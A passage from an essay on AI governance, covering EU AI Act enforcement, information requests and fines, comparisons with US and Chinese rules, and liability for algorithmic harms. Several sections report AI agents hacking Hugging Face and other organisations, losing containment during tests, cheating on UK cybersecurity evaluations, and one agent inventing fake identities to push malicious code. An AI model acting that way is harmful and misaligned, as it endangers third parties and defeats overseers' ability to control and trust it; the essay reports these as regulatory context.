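The European Commission also anticipated some ways a provider could obstruct a test without openly refusing it. A provider can't impose technical limits that seriously interfere with the test. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed, which matters when a test involves many thousands of queries. It can also make the provider stop logging the testers' activity, as far as necessary to keep the test confidential, so that the company can't read the test questions and train its next model on them.

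The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and the company neither chooses nor hires them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. So few organisations can test a frontier model that a strict ban might leave nobody to appoint. The provider can submit reasoned objections to the choice of a particular expert, but the Commission decides.

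Mondaq notes that for some AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people. Oddly, Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power for the models themselves. An official who wanted to ask an engineer why the company dropped a test would probably have to send the company a written question and receive an answer written by its lawyers.

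### Changing a model or taking it off the market

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to carry out the measure can face a fine, so the word "request" is misleading. To require a reduction in risk, the Commission must first have tested the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The text sets no separate threshold for withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", a surprisingly loose standard for the most severe measure.

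A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before it closes the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case without any finding that they broke the rules. Commitments could put a real safeguard in place quickly, but they could also let a company escape with a vague promise, so they need to be specific enough to test.

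Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out the provider's rights at this stage, which it takes from the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks. Under that regulation, an authority normally has to give the exact grounds for a measure, explain how to appeal, and allow the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure is taken. In an emergency, it can act without hearing the company first.

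The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, which means that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. A provider might well challenge such an order in court, because Articles 92 and 101, on which the Commission based the regulation, allow it to write detailed procedures but don't mention interim measures.

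### The fine for saying no

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking a duty, ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly, and failing to carry out a measure. Secondary accounts disagree about the penalty for refusing access. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros for ignoring a request for information or denying access to a model, and 3% or 15 million euros for other violations, but *Article 101* has no lower tier.

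The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99, which sets separate fines for giving false information to national authorities and notified bodies. For a company with annual sales of 20 billion euros, a 1% limit would put the maximum fine at 200 million euros, when the correct maximum is 600 million. With the lower limit, a company hiding a serious violation would do better to refuse access, because the fine for refusing would be a third of the fine for the violation.

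Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but can't show it to the provider. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

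The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission then has another five years to collect the fine, and collecting it may be harder than winning the case if the company has few assets in Europe.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general. For example, a provider must "assess" systemic risks, but the Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can show compliance in other ways.

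*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed nothing but has the same legal duties. Christoph explains that, under its guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in companies that sign and will send more, and more detailed, requests to those that don't. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

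It isn't clear that signatories have earned this trust. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for the training-data summaries that the Act has required since August 2025. They found five, mostly from open-source developers, and four met their standard. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, although anyone can check online whether a company has published a summary, and two of the three had signed the whole Code. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company meets duties outsiders can check, and even weaker evidence that it meets duties they can't.

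### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, although reports disagree about the exact day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both date the first requests to 24 August 2026. The guide on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the confusion. Mätzler is also well placed to know the date, since his firm represents providers of general-purpose models.

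The requests covered copyright and training data, as well as safety and security, including outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies but didn't name them or their countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). According to Mondaq, that figure covers only the copyright requests, which went to companies that had neither published a proper training-data summary nor joined the informal talks. On that account, the Commission turned to formal letters when talking failed, as it had promised.

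It is unclear whether the companies had to reply. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a false answer. It must reply only if the request is made by formal decision. The July amendments brought the same distinction into the AI Act for some AI *systems*, according to Mondaq.

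For *models*, the Act makes no such distinction. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that requests would "become mandatory" in August, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The German news agency dpa reported in *KI-Angriffe* that several Chinese companies had received binding requests. The better reading is that replies were compulsory. But a company facing a fine would point to the word "simple" in the title, and the Commission could have avoided that argument by choosing a different one.

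### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The timing was partly due to security incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

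By 9 October, Virkkunen had confirmed that the Commission was asking both companies for information. In November it sent further questions, which *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

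Both companies replied, and the Commission is assessing their replies. It plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

The Act may not fit these incidents well. It exempts some research, and most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI could argue that the Commission has no authority over a model that never went on sale. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the attack as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, give the Commission a firmer basis, though it would be strange if they were the only agents the law clearly covered.

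### Who reads the answers?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, according to Soares, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The Commission wants to add 38 more for enforcement if the EU's 2027 budget allows it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, another campaign group, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

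These groups want a stronger regulator, so they have a reason to call the present one weak, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports their claim. The small team there needed free model credits from OpenAI to review the transcripts of a single incident. A regulator could hardly accept such credits from a company it might fine, so the AI Office would need its own computing budget, as well as staff who know how to check the work of AI models that read transcripts.

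It has taken some steps towards this. It put out a tender for technical help with safety tests, including tests of AI agents, according to the European Commission. It also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. It has opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from businesses that build on a model, which may be the cheapest improvement.

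There is no public sign that the AI Office has yet used Article 92 to test a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They are right to put this first, because a right to see a model's weights is of little use to an office that can't run the model.

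### Where a company may refuse

Other governments also look at AI models, but their powers differ a great deal. A useful way to compare these powers is to ask whether the company may refuse.

| Route | What the government gets | May the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and access to the model | No, on pain of a fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports and risk summaries that the company writes | It must file them, but needn't let anyone test the model |
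| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plans and reports, from January 2027 | As in California |
| US and UK testing institutes | Access to models, often before release | Yes |
| China's rules on generative AI | A security assessment and a filing before public launch | Only by not offering the service to the public |

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement plainly covers models that never go on sale, which is an advantage over the EU's rules. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2%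 of such a company's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble SB 53, isn't in force yet. It sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million. Neither law gives state officials a right to run their own tests. A prosecutor could seek documents in the usual way, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation, and the most likely source is the company's own reports. California's separate law on outside assessors, SB 813, doesn't fill this gap because it lets companies decide whether to hire one.

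At the federal level, the White House Accord is voluntary. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a federal AI safety board, but it can't compel anything unless Congress passes their bill.

Government testing in the United States and Britain has relied on companies' consent. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests by consent. This approach has produced good work, partly because companies want expert help in finding dangerous abilities. But an institute that depends on consent has to consider whether companies will invite it back, as METR does.

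In spring 2026, before the EU's own powers began, the Commission wanted access to the newest models with strong hacking abilities and had to rely on companies' consent. OpenAI was willing to discuss access, while talks with Anthropic were harder, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic did offer its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

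China goes furthest in requiring companies to submit to review before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the service to the public. If the authorities inspect the company, it must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and ensure that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable.

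Regulators elsewhere might envy the timing, because a check before launch can prevent harm, while a fine comes only after it. But the first category of unacceptable content in the standard is material that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. A Chinese model can therefore pass because it refuses to discuss politics, and passing is little evidence of whether it could help somebody attack a power grid. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover an incident like the one at OpenAI.

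### Should officials have this access at all?

Some critics doubt that governments have the expertise to check AI models. The companies employ many of the people who understand these models best, and pay them more than a government can. That is a good reason to hire outside experts, but not to leave companies unchecked. Britain's institute caught five leading models cheating on its cybersecurity tests, which shows that a state can build a capable team. The AI Office may take longer to build one, because it has a smaller pool of specialists to hire from and 27 governments and a parliament have to agree on its budget.

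Secrecy is a more serious worry, for the public as well as the companies. Officials and their experts must keep business secrets confidential, and outside advisers who read a case file must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor within the next three years. These protections are sensible, but they can't stop an expert from remembering a rival's training method. The Commission hasn't published its August questions, the list of recipients or the replies. It could say much more about what it is asking without revealing trade secrets, and users of these models would then know which safety claims it doubts.

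Access to a model's weights creates another opportunity to steal them. The July regulation lets the Commission ask for access to weights but doesn't require the company to hand over a copy, so testers could do nearly all of their work on the company's own servers, and normally should. The power to switch off logging should be used carefully, because companies also use logs to detect theft. A reasonable compromise would be to stop recording what the testers ask but keep recording how much data leaves the servers.

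Government tests can also hurt uninvolved people. Wright describes how, in late July 2026, agents that the UK institute was testing for hacking skills took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented fake identities and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute's security team noticed the traffic and contained the incident within about an hour, and the institute published a report. The institute handled the incident well, but a less experienced regulator might not have noticed it. Any agency that demands a dangerous model should have to meet the same security standards as the company that built it.

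Political misuse is the hardest problem, because technical safeguards do little about it. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that a US Commerce Department order citing national security had forced it to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The European Commission had to work out what this meant for European users, and warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Trump administration in turn accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Both sides can point to a real security concern, and an outsider can't easily tell a genuine safety order from a favour to a domestic industry.

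The EU's procedure offers some protection, since the Commission must give reasons, hear the company before imposing a fine and defend that fine in an independent court. The protection is weakest for interim measures, where the Commission can act on a first look at the evidence and a court may rule only after the company has lost months of sales. The Commission is also a political body that investigates, decides and negotiates trade deals. It could reduce suspicion that its decisions are political by asking the scientific panel for a published opinion before it withdraws a model, or within a few days afterwards in an emergency. Because the panel's members don't negotiate trade deals, a company would find it harder to dismiss their findings as politics.

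## What do AI companies owe the people their systems affect?

A regulator can fine an AI company, but the fine doesn't reopen anybody's loan application. The Spanish applicant needs rights of their own: to find out that software scored them, to understand the score, to have somebody reconsider it and to recover any money it cost them. European law has rules for each of these, but each set of rules has a gap.

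| What the applicant needs | Legal source | Who owes it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know that software was involved | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15; AI Act, Article 26 | Whoever controls the personal data; the bank | The GDPR's firm duty covers only fully automated decisions, and Article 26 starts in December 2027 |
| To understand the result | GDPR, Article 15; AI Act, Article 86 | Whoever made the automated decision; the bank | A company can resist for years by pleading trade secrets |
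| To contest it | GDPR, Article 22; consumer credit law | Whoever made the automated decision; the bank | The human reviewer may simply repeat the score |
| To recover a loss | GDPR, Article 82; Product Liability Directive | Whoever broke the data rules; the maker or its stand-in in the EU | The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss |

### Finding out that a machine was involved

The main duty already in force comes from the GDPR. A "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must tell people about automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". This wording appears in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union.

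This duty is certain only for decisions covered by Article 22, which are "based solely on automated processing" and seriously affect someone. If a bank employee glances at each score before clicking "refuse", the bank can argue that the employee made the decision.

Article 26 of the AI Act removes that argument. Deployers of most high-risk systems will have to tell people when a system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. But the July amendments delayed this duty, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Some transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but they require chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to be labelled. They don't help someone whose score is sent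 from one computer to another without their being told.

### Who made the decision?

When a bank says it relied on a credit score, the company that produced the score can answer that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, made this argument against a woman identified in court papers as OQ.

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but wouldn't reveal the factors it used or their weights, which it said were trade secrets. She complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, lost, and went to court.

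The German court saw that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave the loan applicant with no explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

The CJEU (2023) ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article uses "decision" broadly, and the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

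The ruling depends on that factual finding about what banks do, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out. The US company has probably made the decision if the Spanish bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but probably hasn't if loan officers read the files and approve a third of the low scorers. The applicant can't know which is true, and the bank has a reason to describe its officers as more independent than they are. New York's employers had the same incentive when they judged whether their hiring software needed an audit.

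SCHUFA was also a controller with its own consumer data. A vendor that only runs software on a bank's instructions is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, in which case the bank owes the explanation. The bank can give a good explanation only if its contract requires the vendor to help.

### What counts as an explanation?

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy.

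Dun & Bradstreet lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final. But the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done enough, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again. By then there were signs that the information she had received was wrong. It showed a very good credit rating, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

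A court-appointed expert thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges that led to each value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation, in plain language, of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy this right, because most people wouldn't understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that they would have passed with a monthly income of 1,900 euros instead of 1,600.

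Telling applicants what change would have altered the decision is more useful to them than a page of algebra. But a company can choose which change to mention. If it tells an applicant to earn 300 euros more, it might be concealing that moving to a different postcode would also have worked.

The CJEU ruled that a company can't refuse access simply by claiming secrecy. It must give the disputed material to the authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling prevents blanket exclusions like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This procedure is a sensible compromise, and close to what a confidential audit does. But by the time the CJEU ruled, the 2019 order had gone unenforced for more than five years.

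Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to ask the deployer what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on their definition of "high-risk", so an applicant probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

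### Getting somebody to reconsider

When a contract or explicit consent justifies an automated decision, Article 22 gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. It doesn't specify what the human must do, and a reviewer who has three minutes per file and sees only the score will probably agree with it.

The EU's revised consumer credit directive gives borrowers better protection. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, the lender owes the applicant an explanation and a human review, even if a person also took part in the assessment. Applicants therefore don't have to prove, as in the SCHUFA case, that the credit score was itself an automated decision. Spain's November decree puts the directive into national law.

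The applicant can also complain to the data protection authority. If it rejects the complaint, a court can review the whole decision, as OQ's case confirmed. People can also complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, but such a complaint only alerts an authority to a possible violation and doesn't oblige it to settle the complainant's case. For some violations, people can also go directly to court. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that they can do so under the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which began on 2 December 2026.

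From 2 December 2027, some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, so it covers the Spanish bank. The bank must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

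Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, send the results to the supervising authority and update the assessment when relevant facts change. Nobody has to send the assessment to the applicant, but it may still help them, because a bank that predicted a problem in writing will find it hard to claim later that the problem was a surprise.

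### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose the applicant borrows 10,000 euros elsewhere for five years at 12% interest, when the bank would have charged 7%. The extra interest comes to about 1,470 euros.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new one counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

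But the directive compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability on their own. The applicant's loss of 1,470 euros is purely financial, so they can't recover it under the directive, however bad the score was.

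It is much more useful when software controls something physical. Suppose a fault in a US company's heating app starts a fire in a flat in Seville. The tenant has to prove that the app was defective, that the fire caused damage and that the defect caused the fire, but most of the evidence is on the company's servers. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the tenant's claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can demand it in an understandable form and must protect trade secrets.
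- The court presumes a defect if the company doesn't disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the tenant shows that they are likely.

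The company can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. This defence could become popular among AI developers, who often can't predict what their models will do.

Because the maker is in the United States, the tenant may instead sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the tenant can sue the firm that stores and ships the product. A distributor can also be liable if it doesn't name a responsible company within a month, and so can some online marketplaces.

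These rules suit physical products such as heaters better than apps. If the tenant downloaded the app from the maker's own website, there may be no importer, warehouse or shop. The AI Act will require foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU, but that duty has been postponed to December 2027. Until then, the tenant may be able to sue only a company abroad, and would face the problem of enforcing a judgment there.

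### The law the EU withdrew

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from September 2022, could have helped the loan applicant. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, it would also have presumed that a company's failure to follow a rule had led to the system's harmful output, though the applicant would still have had to prove the failure. Financial loss and discrimination could have counted as harm if national law allowed it.

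In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Many companies and some governments thought the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and the Commission was under pressure to cut regulation. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. It matters little to the tenant in Seville, but the loan applicant loses the only proposal that would have made it easier to prove a case about financial harm caused by an AI system.

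The applicant can still claim compensation for financial and other damage under Article 82 of the GDPR, but must prove a breach of the data rules and a loss caused by it. A wrong prediction isn't in itself a breach. If the system disadvantages women or an ethnic group, EU equality law applies too. Once the applicant has facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove there was none. But those facts come from comparing many applicants, which one applicant can't do. A consumer organisation might be able to make that comparison and sue for everyone together, and a loss of 1,470 euros is only worth a lawyer's time if the claims are combined.

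### Can a job applicant sue the software company?

The most important American case on this question involves Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. Every application failed. He became suspicious when a rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* in Financial Express.

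He sued Workday in February 2023, not the employers. His main argument is "disparate impact", the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday's answer resembles SCHUFA's. In a court filing quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

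In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to continue on the theory that the company may have acted as the employers' "agent". In June 2026 she also let people outside California sue under that state's discrimination law. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed, trained and ran the software at its California headquarters, so the rejections came from there. If courts keep accepting that reasoning, people elsewhere can sue a vendor in its home state, where its assets are.

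Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its tools look only at job qualifications. Lin has given only preliminary approval to a group making age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She hasn't approved a class action, although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reported that one would go ahead.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject a wider class that could include millions. It argues that each customer sets up the software differently and that most never used one of the three features in dispute. The plaintiffs say Workday applied the same screening logic across its customers, according to a later episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Lin plans a hearing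 on the wider class in March 2027 and hasn't ruled on the age group.

Workday has a point that a tool might disadvantage older applicants at one employer and not at another. But if Workday wins this argument, the 15,000 people would have to bring separate cases, and few would. There have been few lawsuits of this kind, and experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* think one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers use such software.

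### Colorado's weaker second law

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, assess those systems' impact every year and report problems to the state's Attorney General. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a law that Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes as narrower, although some of its duties apply more directly to individual decisions.

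From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether they get a job, a home, insurance or a loan. If the outcome is bad, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's part in it. People can have false data corrected, but not the score itself. A lender can use the notices that federal credit law already requires, if they contain the same information.

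The best part of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is its definition of human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not "default to the system output". The GDPR's text has nothing this specific. But a company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules the state adopted on 19 November, a company that refuses a review on this ground must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

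Colorado's law protects people less against company secrecy than EU law does. A company can withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person it has withheld something, and unlike the CJEU's ruling, the law doesn't send the dispute to a court or regulator.

It is also weak on remedies. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation (National Law Review, *Colorado’s SB 26-189*, 2026). Until 2030, companies get 60 days before enforcement to fix any violation that can be fixed. People harmed by a violation get no new right to sue, although they can still use existing discrimination law. In those cases, developer and deployer share liability according to fault, and a contract can't shift all of it to one of them (Mondaq, *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law*, 2026). That is a sensible response to the argument SCHUFA and Workday both made.

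Business groups still find the law too demanding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and complained that the state hadn't calculated the cost of compliance. The complaint about timing is fair, since companies will have only a few weeks with the final rules before January.

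Enforcement may not begin in January. xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December, to request an injunction. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a court order bars the Attorney General from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, though xAI might not file one.

### California's case against OpenAI

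A state can also sue under laws that weren't written for AI. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He accuses the company of unfair competition, partly for allegedly misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community.

Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, the company chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing.

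CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is true, it is a poor defence, because a company can't excuse harm it causes by pointing out that other companies cause it too.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI companies would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for them. A court could count differently, such as by treating every misleading statement as a violation. More importantly, the state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has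 yet ruled on the claims.

At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly caused to children and adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's suit, filed in June, is the most legally ambitious of those with published details. It names chief executive Sam Altman personally and claims both negligence and strict liability, PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports.

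### Should AI companies owe more?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for this rule for operators of high-risk AI, along with compulsory insurance and a 2 million euro limit on compensation for death or injury. A proposal for financial services, published on the same consumer-law blog as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), would make AI providers liable for damage caused by a system's output.

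The argument for strict liability is that outsiders can rarely prove carelessness inside an AI company, while the company can decide how much to spend on testing. The usual objection is that it would discourage useful products and hurt small firms most. For loans, a better objection is that it's hard to say what counts as a mistake. Even a good scoring system predicts from incomplete information, so it will refuse some people who would have repaid. If the US company had to compensate all of them, it would be paying for the ordinary uncertainty of prediction. Strict liability makes more sense for fires and hacked computers, where it's clear that something went wrong.

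Liability has another weakness for the worst risks. Suppose a test has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A company with $300 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $300 million, and it has too little reason to be careful. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages when a company causes limited harm but comes close to causing a catastrophe too large to insure. The Hugging Face attack might be a candidate for such damages. But a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, and honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

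Compulsory insurance would make sure there was some money to pay claims, and insurers would want to inspect what they insure. Drivers in Europe must already have insurance, and so must the operators of US nuclear reactors, who also contribute to a common pool after a major accident. Loan scoring would be fairly easy to insure because claims would be small and numerous. Frontier models would be much harder because insurers have little history on which to base a price, and a single fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. A compulsory policy with a low limit might even let a company treat a catastrophe as the insurer's problem.

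The mildest proposal is a duty of care, which makes a company liable only if it failed to act reasonably. Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed one for discrimination. Companies object that nobody knows what "reasonable" means for a technology this new. That is true, but courts have faced the same problem with every new technology, and Colorado's law partly addressed it. A company could defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised risk framework and had found and fixed the violation itself. The state later dropped both the duty and the defence. For loan scoring, a duty of care with a similar defence looks like the best of these options, because it would punish a vendor that never tested its system without punishing every wrong prediction.

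### When an audit report reaches the courtroom

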